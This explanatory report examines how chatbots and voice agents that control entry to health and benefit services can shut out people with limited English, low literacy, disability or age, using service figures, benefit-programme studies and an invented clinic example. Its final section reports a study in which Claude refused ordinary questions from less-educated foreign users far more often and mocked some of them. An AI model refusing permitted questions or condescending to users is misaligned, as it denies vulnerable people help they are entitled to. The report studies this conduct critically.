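# Unequal access when chatbots and voice agents control entry to services

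## What a conversational gatekeeper does and who may struggle with one

A conversational gatekeeper is a chatbot or voice agent that handles some or all of the steps people must complete before they reach a service or its staff. For example, a patient might describe a sore throat to a health app and be offered a pharmacy instead of a doctor. A clinic's voice agent might take a caller's name, date of birth and reason for calling, which a receptionist reads later. Receptionists, paper forms and recorded menus have long controlled entry to services. Since about 2023, software has been able to hold something close to an ordinary conversation, and a growing number of services now use it for this purpose.

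A conversational gatekeeper mostly does intake, which means finding out who a person is and what they need before anyone acts on it. It often does triage too, sorting requests by urgency and sending each to the right place. Nurses in the United States have done both by telephone for decades, working from written rules. According to Naved and Luo's 2024 review, *Contrasting rule and machine learning based digital self triage systems*, 95% of the country's nurse call centres use the same set of rules. Early automated versions were quick and convenient but could not notice a muddled answer and ask again, as a nurse could. Naved and Luo thought that newer language software could do this and still be quick and convenient. That may be true for the average caller but not for one with slurred speech or little English.

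### When a chatbot counts as a gatekeeper

Most people who talk to a chatbot about their health do so by choice. OpenAI says more than 40 million people a day ask ChatGPT about health care (Palmer, 2026, *Hospitals roll out chatbots, looking to reclaim their role*). People also choose to use Symptomate, a free symptom checker that belongs to no health system. Its public website logged 116,890 completed sessions between late January and early August 2025, according to *Demographics, Clinical Content, Use Patterns, and Care-Seeking Intent*. People who give up on Symptomate halfway lose some advice but can still phone their doctor. If a voice agent answers the doctor's phone, a caller who gives up on it may lose the appointment.

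A web form can also control entry to a service, but people can usually look ahead, stop, and ask a relative to fill in the rest. A conversational system chooses each question based on the last answer, which suits people who can say what is wrong but cannot find the right box on a form, and is harder for people who need time or help. A keypad phone menu requires even less of callers, who only have to press a number, but it can also fail. In a Philippine programme that phoned patients with HIV, the system probably failed to register key tones in about 32% of answered calls, according to *Delivering an mHealth Adherence Support Intervention for Patients With HIV*.

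Whether a system is a gatekeeper depends on whether another route to the service remains and how much time, money or effort that route takes. The voice agent at a neurology practice in Boca Raton, Florida, is close to the strictest kind. It has answered every incoming call first since March 2026, according to *Artificial Intelligence-Driven Call Center Operations in a High-Volume Neurology Practice* (Espinosa, Espinosa and Espinosa, 2026). Callers can ask for a person at any point and the practice honours the request, but they have to get it across to the agent first.

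The new triage tool in the NHS App, the health service's app for patients in England, sits near the other end. Patients can still contact their GP practice in the old ways, according to NHS England's *NHS accelerates artificial intelligence rollout to cut waiting times*. How useful this is depends on how long callers wait. Waits will grow if practices move receptionists off the phones, and shrink if enough patients switch to the app, which would also help people who never use it. In the first trial, at a practice in Sussex, 29% fewer people queued on the phone, which points towards shorter waits. But Pulse's *NHS England to speed up rollout of app AI triage tool* notes that NHS England has not published how many patients used the tool, whether demand moved from the phone to online requests, or how the practice's total workload changed.

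People can also have less choice about using a chatbot than it seems. Ghosh, Narayanan Venkit and colleagues (2026) argue in *What if AI systems weren't chatbots?* that organisations and markets push people towards chatbots while presenting their use as optional. Their argument covers general-purpose chatbots and excludes limited-domain agents, but it seems to apply more strongly to an agent that answers a clinic's only phone number. In heise online's *ChatGPT as a doctor replacement?*, Ute Schmid, a professor at the University of Bamberg, said that insurers and GPs could recommend a quality-assured chatbot as a first point of access, but that nobody should have to use one.

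### Where services use them

England has the largest plan, under which the NHS App tool should reach more than 200,000 patients in the year from July 2026 and every App user by April 2028. The government has also pledged to make the App a "full front door to the NHS" by 2028, and Full Fact's *Is the government on track to make the NHS App* tracks that pledge. A separate product, Rapid Health's Smart Triage, already lets over a million patients book appointments through the App, according to The Next Web's *NHS App will use AI to triage patients* (2026). Some GP surgeries have put a voice agent, such as Emma, on their phone lines.

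In the United States, Naved and Luo checked the websites of 647 health systems and found public self-triage tools on about 50 of them, including six tools that covered only COVID. They found no health system that had published a large language model for handling patients' own accounts of their symptoms. That count is two years old and no longer current. Kaiser Permanente's Southern California medical group runs a navigator in its patient portal that lets 4.9 million patients describe what they need in their own words (Lubell, 2026). Hartford HealthCare in Connecticut launched a chatbot called PatientGPT to tens of thousands of patients in April 2026, and HealthTech (2026) reported that it was on track to invite more than a million adults by the end of the year. Sutter Health in California tried Emmie, a chatbot from the medical-records company Epic, on fewer than 100 people. Reid Health (2026),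 which serves Indiana and Ohio, opened Emmie to its patients in May.

Surveys of "AI adoption" overstate the use of conversational gatekeepers. In Fierce Healthcare's *Health system AI adoption surges in 2026 with execs reporting increased ROI* (2026), 75% of 120 US health systems had at least one AI application, up from 59% a year before. But that figure counts any application, including note-taking and billing, so it is a poor measure of how many patients meet a machine first.

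Outside health care, the US Social Security Administration has put a voice agent on its national phone line. Many McDonald's restaurants have job applicants start with Olivia, a chatbot made by Paradox that collects their contact details and the shifts they can work.

### Why services adopt them

Many services did not have the prompt, capable receptionist with whom chatbots and voice agents are usually compared, and an unanswered phone shuts people out just as a bad chatbot does. At the Florida practice, each employee could take one call at a time, 400 to 500 calls came in daily, and the backlog of unanswered messages often exceeded 500. People with a new seizure or a sudden severe headache waited in the same queue as people who wanted to move an appointment. Espinosa and colleagues report that the backlog fell below ten after the practice introduced the voice agent, and they estimate labour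 savings of about $216,500 a year. This is a simple before-and-after comparison of their own practice, but the size of the change is hard to dismiss.

Shortages of staff and money are common reasons for using these agents. According to Pulse, NHS England said earlier in 2026 that it needed the App tool because the "money isn't there" to meet demand for GPs by other means. The Sussex trial practice serves 23,000 rural patients across four sites. Limited opening hours are another reason. Druid, which sells such agents, found that 29% of patient contacts in its own data fell outside business hours. Rajan (2026), in *AI conversational agents as population health infrastructure*, adds that chatbots are cheap to scale, can work in several languages and can operate where clinicians are scarce. For example, a small clinic might be able to offer an agent that speaks Vietnamese even if it couldn't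 employ a receptionist who does.

American hospitals also have a commercial reason. Palmer says they are trying to win back conversations that patients now have with ChatGPT and steer those patients towards care in their own system.

### One request, stage by stage

If a 70-year-old man has had a numb hand for two days and wants to see a neurologist, his request can fail at six places.

The patient has to find out how to reach the service. This is easy by phone at the Florida practice, which kept its old number and forwards the calls. An app takes more steps. Members of Kaiser Permanente in Northern California had to register for the portal, activate an account and sign in with a password before they could use it, according to *Examining Whether Patient Portal and Video Visit Use Differs by Race*, which covers 2019 and 2020.

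The caller then has to start the conversation. The voice agent answers at once, so nobody waits on hold; Espinosa and colleagues cite research in which at least 60% of patients hung up after more than a minute on hold. But some people will not talk to a machine. In a Health Foundation survey reported by Pulse, only 49% of the public said they would be willing to use the NHS App tool. The Florida practice takes 400 to 500 calls a day, yet the agent's log shows about 64 encounters a day, roughly one for every seven calls. Repeat calls may explain part of the gap, because an encounter can be a whole message thread. Another part may be callers who hung up, the group a study of access most needs to count.

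Next the system has to understand him. On the phone, software called a speech recogniser first turns his voice into text. It learns which sounds go with which words from many hours of recorded speech, so it tends to make more mistakes with voices unlike those in the recordings. If he types, the system doesn't need this step, but his spelling can cause mistakes instead.

The text then usually goes to a large language model, a program trained on a huge amount of writing to predict which words come next. The model can use the conversation so far and the service's instructions to interpret "my hand's gone dead" as numbness and produce a sensible next question, but it can also produce a fluent sentence that is wrong.

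Callers have to answer the gatekeeper's questions. The Florida agent collects a full name, date of birth, callback number, email address, postal address, insurance details and the reason for the call, so a caller without an email address is already in difficulty. Symptom checkers ask more questions. Naved and Luo give an average of 17.5 for systems built on fixed rules and 29.2 for those built on machine learning, and they note that many people drop out before finishing. Hartford's chatbot combines the two methods. When patients bring up their own symptoms, it switches to an intake mode that uses fixed clinical flowcharts, and its tone becomes noticeably more brusque.

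The software then routes the patient. In Florida, it sends the call to the front desk, clinical or billing inbox, and sends a possible emergency straight to clinical staff. Kaiser's navigator estimates urgency from the patient's own words, so its accuracy depends on what the patient manages to write. Lubell reports that in a study of 3 million encounters, it caught 96% of high-risk symptoms and chose the right care option about 82% of the time.

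Last, he has to act on the result, by waiting for the callback, accepting the slot or driving to the emergency department. At Kaiser, patients left fewer than 3% of sessions unfinished, but the adjusted rate of successful bookings was about 54%. A session counts as complete once the patient selects a care option, so a low abandonment rate doesn't show that people got care. The remaining 46% are not all failures, because some patients will have wanted to message a doctor instead of booking an appointment. *Why Kaiser Permanente is adding AI to its patient portal*, in Becker's Hospital Review, compares the 3% with 30% before the navigator. That would be a large improvement, but the study lists proper baseline measures as work still to do.

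### Taking a message or deciding the outcome

How much harm an error does depends on what the software decides. Vanderbilt Health in Tennessee offers an optional assistant that asks a few follow-up questions and helps the patient write a clearer message to the care team. If the assistant garbles something, a clinician still reads the message and can ask the patient about it. When software decides how urgent a problem is, a patient may follow its advice and never reach anyone who could catch a mistake.

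| System | What the software decides | Other way in | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vanderbilt message assistant | Nothing; it helps with the wording | Write the message without it | Vanderbilt Health |
| Florida neurology voice agent | Which inbox, and whether to alert clinical staff | Ask the agent for a person | Espinosa and colleagues |
| Kaiser navigator | Urgency and the care options on offer | Call centre | Lubell; Becker's Hospital Review |
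| Hartford PatientGPT | Emergency room, urgent care, telehealth or own doctor | Patients join by invitation | Palmer; HealthTech |
| NHS App triage tool | Which service, or what clinicians see when they prioritise | Phone and other existing routes | NHS England |

Clinicians worry most about under-triage, which means rating a case as less urgent than it is. Hartford's own adversarial testing found failures, including under-triage, in 8.5% of high-risk scenarios. Palmer notes that the study did not specify the scenarios, so the rate is hard to interpret, and a pilot of 400 real conversations found no apparent safety problems. Clinicians now review about 20 random conversations a day, and a second AI agent reviews every conversation. But there is very little to review when a patient closes the app at the first question.

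Benefit agencies and employers can use a chatbot or voice agent to decide whether applicants are eligible. A misunderstood answer about income or working hours can then end an application.

### Four sources of difficulty

Language is the most obvious barrier. The US Census Bureau's household survey found that more than 25 million people speak English less than "very well", about one in twelve of those aged five and over. In England and Wales, the 2021 census found that about a million people spoke English badly or not at all.

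Low literacy affects more people. In the 2023 Survey of Adult Skills, an international test of working-age adults, 28% of Americans scored at Level 1 or below, where people can find a fact in a short text but struggle with longer ones. A voice agent may suit these adults better than a chat window.

MedCity News' *AI Is Becoming the Front Door to Healthcare* quotes federal figures showing that more than 70 million American adults, or 28.7%, have a disability. Its author, who works for a company that sells accessibility services, describes blind patients whose screen readers, programs that read a page aloud, encounter unlabeled buttons. He also describes people with limited hand movement who get stuck in a chatbot that doesn't respond to the keyboard. But the federal count also includes people who have trouble walking and may type without difficulty, and a deaf person may find a chat window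 far easier than a phone call.

About 61 million Americans, 18% of the population, are 65 or older. Many use apps daily, but others have weaker hearing, a quieter voice, or no smartphone.

These figures measure groups, and only some people in each group will struggle. Adding the figures together would count some people more than once. Disability becomes more common with age, and the American literacy test is in English, so its low scorers include people who read well in Spanish. These overlaps matter because one difficulty can prevent a remedy for another from working. The Northern California portal offered some content in Spanish and none in other non-English languages, so an older Cantonese speaker who had learned to log in still found the page in English. Text chat helps a deaf patient only if that patient reads the language well.

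## How accurate conversations can still change who is served

Every stage of a request loses some people, and the losses multiply. Take everyone in a group who needs a service. Let *s* be the share who start a conversation with the gatekeeper, *c* the completion rate (the share of starters who reach the end) and *r* the share of finished conversations that end in the right answer or route. Let *h* be the share of the whole group whom human fallback rescues, meaning people who got nowhere with the system but reached a member of staff and got what they needed. The group's served share is then:

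served share = (*s* × *c* × *r*) + *h*

Accuracy on completed conversations is *r*, one of the four terms. It is the easiest to measure because a reviewer can pull finished conversations from the log and mark each one right or wrong. Measuring *s* requires counting people who needed the service and may have left no record.

### An invented example

Suppose a clinic serves two groups, A and B, each with 1,000 people in need. With a staffed phone line, 650 people in A and 550 in B get what they need. The others give up on hold, ring outside opening hours or never ring. The clinic then replaces the phone line with a chatbot and at first offers no human fallback, so *h* is zero.

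| Stage | Group A | Group B | A's rate ÷ B's rate | Share of the gap (log scale) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 95% (950 people) | 80% (800 people) | 1.19 | 26% |
| Complete | 95% (903) | 60% (480) | 1.58 | 70% |
| Correct route | 92% (830) | 90% (432) | 1.02 | 3% |

The chatbot gets 1,262 people to the right place, up from 1,200, and 91% of completed conversations end correctly. Those overall figures don't show that 180 more people in A now reach the right place, while 118 fewer in B do. Splitting accuracy by group wouldn't reveal the problem, because accuracy is nearly the same in both, at 92% and 90%. A review of errors would cover the roughly 120 people whom the chatbot sent to the wrong place, most of them in A, but not the roughly 618 who never finished a conversation, 520 of whom are in B.

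The last two columns show where the gap comes from. A's served share is 1.92 times B's, and 1.92 is the product of the three ratios in the table. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, so each stage's contribution can be expressed as a share of the total. Accuracy accounts for about 3% of the gap and completion for 70%. The split doesn't show which stage would cost least to improve, but it does show that better accuracy can have only a limited effect. A chatbot that never made a routing mistake would still serve only 480 people in B.

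The completion rate has far more room to improve. If B's rose from 60% to 76%, B would be back at 550. At 85%, B would reach 612, well above its phone-line figure. That could happen if the chatbot speaks B's main language and the receptionists never did. The formula applies equally to phone lines and chatbots, so a group that did badly on the phone may do better with a chatbot.

Accuracy can also go up because people leave. Suppose 80 of B's 480 finishers have trouble making themselves understood, and the chatbot routes only half of them correctly. The clinic adds more questions and all 80 give up. The chatbot still sends 392 of the remaining 400 to the right place, so accuracy for B rises from 90% to 98% while the number served falls by 40.

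The example counts people rather than conversations, which matters when people try again. If everyone in B who gave up made one more attempt with the same 60% chance of finishing, B's total would reach 605. That is probably too hopeful, because someone whose spelling the chatbot couldn't interpret the first time will spell the same way the next time.

### Fixed capacity and human fallback

So far, the clinic has been able to see everyone who gets through. Many services can't, and then easier entry for one group leaves fewer places for the other. Suppose the clinic has only 1,200 appointments, as many as it filled with the phone line, and shares them in proportion to the requests from each group. B gets about 411 of them, 139 fewer than with the phone line. Of those 139 people, 118 failed to get through the chatbot. The other 21 got through but lost their places because of the extra requests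 from A.

Proportional sharing is an assumption fairly favorable to B. If the clinic hands out appointments in order of arrival and A's requests all come in first, B gets only 370. Sorting by urgency would help B if its remaining requests are more serious than A's, which is plausible when only determined people get through. It still wouldn't help people whose requests never arrived.

Human fallback has the opposite effect. Suppose half of the people who start but don't finish reach a member of staff, who routes 95% of them correctly. In B, 320 people start but don't finish, so 160 reach a person and 152 of them get what they need. That brings B's total to 584, above its old level on the phone line. A gains only about 23 because few people in A drop out.

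| Arrangement | A served | B served | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staffed phone line | 650 | 550 | 1,200 |
| Chatbot alone | 830 | 432 | 1,262 |
| Chatbot alone, 1,200 appointments | 789 | 411 | 1,200 |
| Chatbot with fallback | 853 | 584 | 1,437 |
| Chatbot with fallback, 1,200 appointments | 712 | 488 | 1,200 |

With unlimited appointments, the fallback has to catch about 39% of B's dropouts for B to be as well off as it was on the phone. When appointments are scarce, as in the bottom row, B is still 62 people short of its old position even with the fallback, because A's requests have grown by more than B's. A clinic in that position would have to reserve some appointments for people who come in by other routes, or add more.

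A handover inside the chatbot also doesn't help the 200 people in B who never start using it. They need a phone number or a front desk that doesn't depend on the chatbot. Adding a fallback also lowers containment, a common measure of the share of contacts that end inside the automated system without reaching a person. At the clinic, containment drops from 100% to about 90%, so a manager with a containment target would be tempted to remove the fallback even though it lets the clinic serve 175 more people.

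### Whether effort can screen out people who need less

The example treats every need as equal. If the 118 people whom B lost had minor complaints, the clinic might be glad of the space, and economists have a serious argument that barriers can deter people who need a service less. Nichols and Zeckhauser (1982), in *Targeting Transfers through Restrictions on Recipients*, noted that an agency often can't observe who needs help most, but it can make help tiresome to get. They called a pure burden like this an "ordeal". Suppose one applicant would gain 100 units of well-being from a benefit and another only 10. If the effort of qualifying takes 11 units from each, the first still gains 89 and applies, while the second would lose 1 and doesn't apply. Eyal and Herlitz list long waits, travel and form-filling as examples of ordeals in health care.

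A hurdle can leave the people it is meant to favour better off even if the hurdle itself hurts them. Nichols and Zeckhauser worked through a case with a low earner who should receive a transfer and a high earner who might cut back on work to qualify. If the low earner may work as much as she likes, the largest transfer that doesn't tempt the high earner is 1.25. Capping her earnings below what she would choose hurts her a little, but it would hurt a high earner posing as her more. This makes pretending much less attractive, so the transfer can rise to 1.575. She ends up better off, and so does the pair taken together.

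The whole argument depends on that condition. Nichols and Zeckhauser wrote that sorting improves when an ordeal is less of a burden for people who benefit more, and they chose a medical example to fit. Medicaid, the US public insurance for people on low incomes, would pay for a girl with viral encephalitis only if she stayed in hospital, though she preferred to be at home. President Reagan had the rule waived for her. Nichols and Zeckhauser thought such a rule might still sort well on average, because most very sick people would choose the hospital anyway and so lose nothing by it.

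The same reasoning gives the opposite result when the cost falls on a different group. Deshpande and Li (2019) show this in *Who Is Screened Out?* with a simple model of disability benefits. The model has two types of people, those who can work and those who can't, and each person applies if the benefit minus the cost of applying is worth more to them than working. Personal taste for work is spread evenly across a range. When a new hurdle raises the cost of applying by Δ*c* for one type, the share of that type who apply falls by Δ*c* divided by the width of the range. So the hurdle screens out a larger share of whichever type has the larger increase in cost. Deshpande and Li suggest that time may be a larger cost for people who can work, because they could be earning, and that complicated paperwork may be a larger cost for people who can't.

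Suppose the person who would gain 100 in the earlier example is a woman recovering from a stroke, and the person who would gain 10 is a man who types fluently. If the burden of an automated conversation is 120 for her and 5 for him, she leaves because the burden exceeds her gain, and he stays.

### What happened when agencies raised or lowered the hurdles

The best evidence on whether real hurdles behave like the first case or the second comes from studies of benefit programmes. None of these studies involved a chatbot, but each changed the effort required to enter a programme and tracked who got in.

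Between 2000 and the mid-2010s, the US Social Security Administration closed 118 field offices. Staff at these offices help people fill in disability applications, but separate state offices make the medical decision. Deshpande and Li compared areas that lost their nearest office with areas that lost theirs several years later. After a closing, applications fell by 10% and the number of people receiving benefits fell by 16%, a decline that Deshpande and Li describe as persistent. The share of applications that succeeded also fell, by about 7%, which is the opposite of what would be expected if the closings had mostly discouraged people with weak claims.

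The medical decisions had not changed, so an audit would have found them as accurate as before. Similarly, an audit of completed conversations would find no problem with the chatbot in the example.

The hurdle reduced applications most among people in the middle of the severity range. Applications fell by 34% among people whom the agency refused at first and accepted on appeal, and by 17% among people with serious conditions that might improve. They fell by only about 5% among people whose claims the agency would never have accepted and by 3% among the most severely disabled. The most disabled people had the most to gain and could be fairly sure of approval, so they kept applying. People with weaker claims often had few skills and poor job prospects, which also made the benefit worth pursuing.

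Applications also fell more among people who hadn't finished high school (14%) than among college graduates (5%). The estimated fall was 11% for people who didn't speak English and 6% for those who did, but the estimate for English speakers is too imprecise to establish a difference between the groups. Online applications rose by 14%, mostly among high school graduates, so applying online helped some people but did less for those with the least schooling.

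Deshpande and Li attributed 54% of the fall in applications to crowding at the remaining offices, only 4% to longer drives, and the rest to other difficulties of switching offices. Average waits for people who walked in rose by less than five minutes, but slow cases piled up, and crowding affects people who phone as well as those who visit. Applications also fell by 4.6% in areas near the neighbouring offices, which had stayed open. This is displacement again, and a chatbot that actually clears a queue could undo some of it.

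Whether the closings did harm overall depends on who should get disability benefits. Deshpande and Li estimated that, by the government's standard, the social costs were 5.4 times the social benefits. If only the most severely disabled count as deserving, the closings come out as a net gain.

The results of a large experiment with food assistance were closer to Nichols and Zeckhauser's view. In *Take-Up and Targeting*, Finkelstein and Notowidigdo (2019) studied about 30,000 people in Pennsylvania aged 60 or over who probably qualified for SNAP, the US food-assistance programme, but weren't enrolled. One group got a letter saying that they were likely to be eligible and giving the state's phone number. Another got nearly the same letter with the number of a charity, Benefits Data Trust, whose staff filled in the application with callers over the phone and helped them gather the documents.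 A control group got nothing. After nine months, 6% of the control group had enrolled, compared with 11% of those sent only the letter and 18% of those also offered help.

The extra enrollees were better off than the people who enrolled unprompted. SNAP pays less as income rises, and the average monthly benefit was $146 in the control group, $115 with the letter and $101 with the letter and help. The extra enrollees had also been less ill. So the original hurdle had been screening out people with less need, as the theory of ordeals predicts.

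Only about 30% of the people who got a letter called the number. The other 70% looked needier than the callers on every measure the researchers had. In the served-share formula, the phone help raised completion among people who had already started. About 60% of callers applied with help, compared with about 30% without it. The help could not reach people who never opened the letter. This matters for human fallback because the people a good helpline helps may not be the worst off.

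People whose main language wasn't English made up 6% of enrollees in the control group and 3% in the group with help. But the two groups were almost the same size and three times as many people enrolled with help, so the rounded percentages imply about 37 such enrollees without help and about 56 with it. A group can make up a smaller share of enrollees even when a larger share of its members enroll, so it would be a mistake to withdraw the help because of the drop from 6% to 3%.

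### Why the studies disagree

The closest precedent for chatbots and voice agents that control entry to services is Indiana's automation of its welfare system. In 2007 the state handed welfare administration to IBM, which replaced face-to-face caseworkers with phone and online systems. The change reached about two-thirds of counties before the state stopped the rollout in 2009. *Certification and Recertification in Welfare Programs* (Wu and Meyer, 2023) compared those counties with the rest, using records on nearly 3 million recipients. A year after the change, enrolment had fallen by 15% in SNAP, by 24% in cash welfare for families and by 4% in Medicaid. Medicaid enrolment was still 2% lower in the affected counties four years after the system ended.

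Applicants faced long waits at call centres, little personal help and less tolerance for mistakes. These burdens mainly kept out people with less need at first application, but mainly removed people with lower incomes, less education and more disability at renewal, when recipients must prove again that they qualify. Wu and Meyer explain this by the mix of people at each stage. Some first-time applicants have little to gain and quickly give up when the process gets harder. Most of them have gone by renewal, so the people who fail then are those who find the process hardest.

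If that is right, a benefit agency should worry more about putting a chatbot in charge of renewals than of first applications. But the explanation doesn't quite fit Deshpande and Li, who found that targeting got worse even for first applications. Disability may be a special case, because the condition that entitles someone to help can also stop them from asking for it.

Herd and Moynihan (2025), in *Administrative Burdens in the Social Safety Net*, divide administrative burden into three parts: learning that a service exists and what it requires, complying with its demands, and the emotional strain of dealing with it. They argue that people with the fewest resources and greatest needs may struggle most with these burdens. In their view, someone who gives up may have wanted the benefit badly but been unable to get through, whereas the theory of ordeals treats giving up as a sign that the person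 didn't value the benefit very much.

In *Human Capital and Administrative Burden*, Christensen, Aarøe and colleagues (2019) describe a catch-22 in who gets public help. Dealing with an agency takes what psychologists call executive functioning: planning ahead, staying on task when it gets frustrating, and noticing one's own mistakes. Poverty, illness and ageing all tend to reduce this ability, and they also make people more likely to need help. The paper is mostly a theoretical argument with examples from other research, so it explains why the effect should exist more than it shows how large it is.

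This work suggests that a hurdle sorts applicants better when they differ a lot in how much they would gain, when they know roughly what they would gain, and when the hurdle burdens everyone about equally or burdens the less needy more. It sorts them worse when need itself makes the hurdle harder or when needier people underestimate what they would get. Finkelstein and Notowidigdo found signs of such underestimation in Pennsylvania.

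### Why a conversation may sort by fluency

A chatbot or voice agent that controls entry to a service changes the kind of effort required more than the amount. Instead of waiting on hold, people must describe a problem in words, understand the reply and keep answering questions. Waiting on hold is some burden for most people, but the burden of a conversation varies enormously, from almost nothing for a fluent typist to more than the appointment is worth for someone who can't get the system to understand her.

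There is little reason to think that this burden falls as need rises. A severe headache gives a caller more reason to persist but doesn't improve her English. Some illnesses add to the burden. A stroke can slur speech, breathlessness makes long answers difficult, and the man with the numb hand from earlier will type more slowly. In such cases the burden is greatest for the people the service is most meant to reach, the reverse of the hospital example from 1982.

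The case for ordeals is also weaker for clinic intake than for welfare applications, because it assumes that the agency can't observe need. A triage system asks about need directly, and the answers are a far better guide to it than the patient's willingness to sit through the questions. Sorting people by their answers is a legitimate part of triage. If the questions work, also sorting people by effort adds little, and if they don't, the service can't tell whether the people who gave up were the ones who could wait.

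A chatbot can also lower each of the three burdens. Someone who doesn't know which department to ask for no longer has to find out. Some people may find it easier to type about debt or incontinence than to tell a receptionist. The queues that chatbots replace also affected some groups more than others. In the American disability offices, crowding deterred people with little schooling more than it deterred graduates. Replacing a queue with a conversation can therefore be fairer to people who converse easily but had trouble waiting, such as shift workers who can't spend the morning on hold. It will probably be less fair to people who had time to wait but struggle to explain themselves.

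### Tuning the system on the people who got through

These effects can grow over time if a system's operators improve it with data from its own users. In the clinic example, B makes up half of people in need but only 35% of completed conversations. A team that adjusts the chatbot to do better on those conversations will spend about two-thirds of its effort on A.

Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues (2018), in *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization*, worked out what happens when this goes on for many rounds. Their opening example is a speech recogniser that makes few mistakes on average and many with minority accents. Speakers with those accents get discouraged and stop using it, so the next version learns from fewer of them and may serve them worse. In the model, each group's size follows a simple rule:

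users next round = (users this round × share who stay) + newcomers

The higher a group's error rate, the smaller the share of its members who stay. After each round, the developers retrain the system to minimize the average error across those who remain.

A system can come to serve one group badly even if it starts out serving both almost equally well. In one simulation, two groups began at the same size and with nearly the same high accuracy, and 1,000 newcomers joined each group every round. Chance left one group with slightly fewer users. Retraining then slightly favoured the larger group, so a few more of the smaller group's users left, and the cycle repeated. After 500 rounds, the smaller group had almost vanished from the data and the system served it badly. In most repeats, the collapse came after round 300.

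Suppose a system has a single setting for everyone, and half of its users do best with it at −1 and half at +1. A setting of 0 treats both groups alike. But if a few more people from the −1 group turn up, the setting that works best on average moves towards −1. The system then makes smaller errors for that group and more of them stay, while people in the other group do worse and leave. With the rates of leaving that Hashimoto and colleagues assumed, the setting can only settle at one end or the other. A system flexible enough to serve both groups well wouldn't face this trade-off, and large language models may be closer to that than the simple models of 2018.

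Developers can partly remedy this by minimising the worst error that any sufficiently large group might be suffering, rather than the average error. They don't need to know who belongs to which group, because in practice the method gives extra weight to the cases the system handles badly. In the simulation above, it kept accuracy at about 80%. The researchers also tried it on software that suggests the next word as people type. They asked crowdworkers to retype tweets written in African-American English or standard American English, then asked whether they would keep using the software. For the African-American English tweets, the share who said they would rose from 70% to 85%, and median satisfaction rose from 3.7 to 4.0 out of 5, with a slight fall for the other tweets. The later rounds were simulated from the survey answers, so the study did not observe whether people actually kept using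 the software.

The remedy gives more weight to conversations that went badly, so it can help a conversational gatekeeper only if those conversations are in the data. Hashimoto and colleagues point out that no training method can help a group that has almost disappeared from the data. They also considered their method unsuitable for high-stakes decisions such as loans and admissions, which seems to rule out benefit eligibility as well.

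A later paper, *Group Retention when Using Machine Learning in Sequential Decision Making* (2019), adds that a fairness rule keeps a group in the data only if the rule addresses the reason people leave. At the clinic, people in B leave because they can't finish the conversation. Equalising accuracy on completed conversations would close the accuracy gap of two percentage points but leave the 35-point gap in completion unchanged.

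It is hard to say how strong this loop is in real services. Patients can't drop a clinic as easily as a typing aid, so the model may overestimate how many leave for good. But it may also underestimate the problem, because newcomers in the model keep arriving at the same rate whatever they have heard from their neighbours. The loop can also occur without automatic retraining. A manager who rewrites the chatbot's instructions based on transcripts of finished conversations is also learning only from the people who got through.

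The absence of these people also distorts estimates of need. Services often estimate how much care each group needs from how much it has used, because they have those records. *Can Digital Tools Fix Bias in Mental Health Triage?* (Rush, 2026) quotes Saravanan Thirumalai Thangarajan, a visiting scientist at Harvard's school of public health, who said that many triage models do this even though "utilization reflects access, not illness burden". After a year with the chatbot alone, the invented clinic's records would show 830 people from A and 432 from B. A model trained on those records would estimate that A needs almost twice as much care, although both groups have the same number of people in need. If the clinic then divided its 1,200 appointments according to that estimate, it would build the chatbot's completion gap into its allocation policy.

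Using records from before the chatbot wouldn't solve this. The phone line served 650 people in A and 550 in B, so those records also understate B's need, though by less. Past triage decisions have a similar flaw when developers treat them as the correct answers. Rush describes a study of more than 74,000 visits to children's emergency departments, in which staff were more likely to under-triage children who were Black or Hispanic or whose families preferred Spanish. A system that copied those decisions perfectly would score very well on accuracy and repeat the error. Digital intake has the advantage that it can ask everyone the same core questions and keep the answers, so a hospital can at least look for such a pattern among the patients who finish.

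## Tests of language models with users of different fluency and education

Researchers can study accuracy on completed conversations, one term in the served-share formula, without any patients. They ask a language model a question with a known answer, then ask it again with one thing changed. The change may be in the wording, such as added misspellings, or in what the message reveals about the person asking. If the answers differ, the change probably caused the difference. But a model can also answer the same question differently by chance, so careful testers ask each version several times.

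The cause is harder to isolate in records from a real service, because patients who write poor English may also be older or sicker than those who write it well, and so may need different advice. The invented clinic's chatbot was almost equally accurate for both groups. Tests with edited questions give some idea of whether real chatbots are too.

### Describing the person who asks

Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara (2024), in *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users*, put a short user self-introduction before each question and varied the user's education, English proficiency and country of origin. One invented user was a Harvard-trained neuroscientist from Boston. Another was Alexei, from a small Russian village, who says "I speak English but not fancy, yes?" The researchers tested GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and the much smaller Llama 3-8B on 1,000 multiple-choice science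 questions and 817 questions about common misconceptions. They also asked every question without an introduction.

On the misconception questions, all three models gave fewer correct answers to users with little schooling and to non-native speakers of English. On the science questions, accuracy fell most clearly for Claude, while GPT-4's drops were too small to rule out chance. The models were generally least accurate for non-native speakers with little schooling.

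In a further experiment, the introductions were nearly identical except for the user's schooling and country. Claude's share of correct answers was:

| User described in the introduction | Science questions | Misconception questions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 95.6% | 78.2% |
| Highly educated American | 94.1% | 76.5% |
| Highly educated Iranian | 94.8% | 77.4% |
| American with little schooling | 91.7% | 74.1% |
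| Iranian with little schooling | 69.3% | 66.2% |

On the science questions, low education lowered accuracy by about four points for the American user, and being Iranian lowered it by less than one point for the educated user, but the two together lowered it by 26. An audit that checked education and nationality separately could miss most of the combined effect. GPT-4 showed no significant differences in the same experiment. Llama did worse on the science questions with every introduction, dropping 21 points even for the highly educated American, so any irrelevant paragraph may have been enough to lower its accuracy.

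Some of Claude's lost accuracy came from refusals, which counted as wrong answers. Claude refused 10.9% of questions from foreign users with little schooling, compared with 3.6% of questions without an introduction and 3.0% of those from Americans with little schooling. The other two models refused these foreign users' questions no more often than questions without an introduction. The researchers found condescending or mocking language in 44% of Claude's refusals to less educated users. When one villager asked which day of the menstrual cycle ovulation usually occurs on, Claude replied that this had nothing to do with the fishing and folk music he had mentioned. It answered the same question correctly for everyone else.

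Newer models have replaced the ones tested, so the figures shouldn't be used to describe a chatbot that a clinic would install today. The introductions were also caricatures. Some of Claude's replies opened with a stage direction about speaking broken English, which suggests it was playing the character rather than talking down to a user. Poole-Dayan and colleagues acknowledge that people don't usually introduce themselves this way, but point out that chatbots with a memory now carry personal details from one conversation to the next. A chatbot or voice agent that controls entry to a service also has such details, because it collects them during intake.

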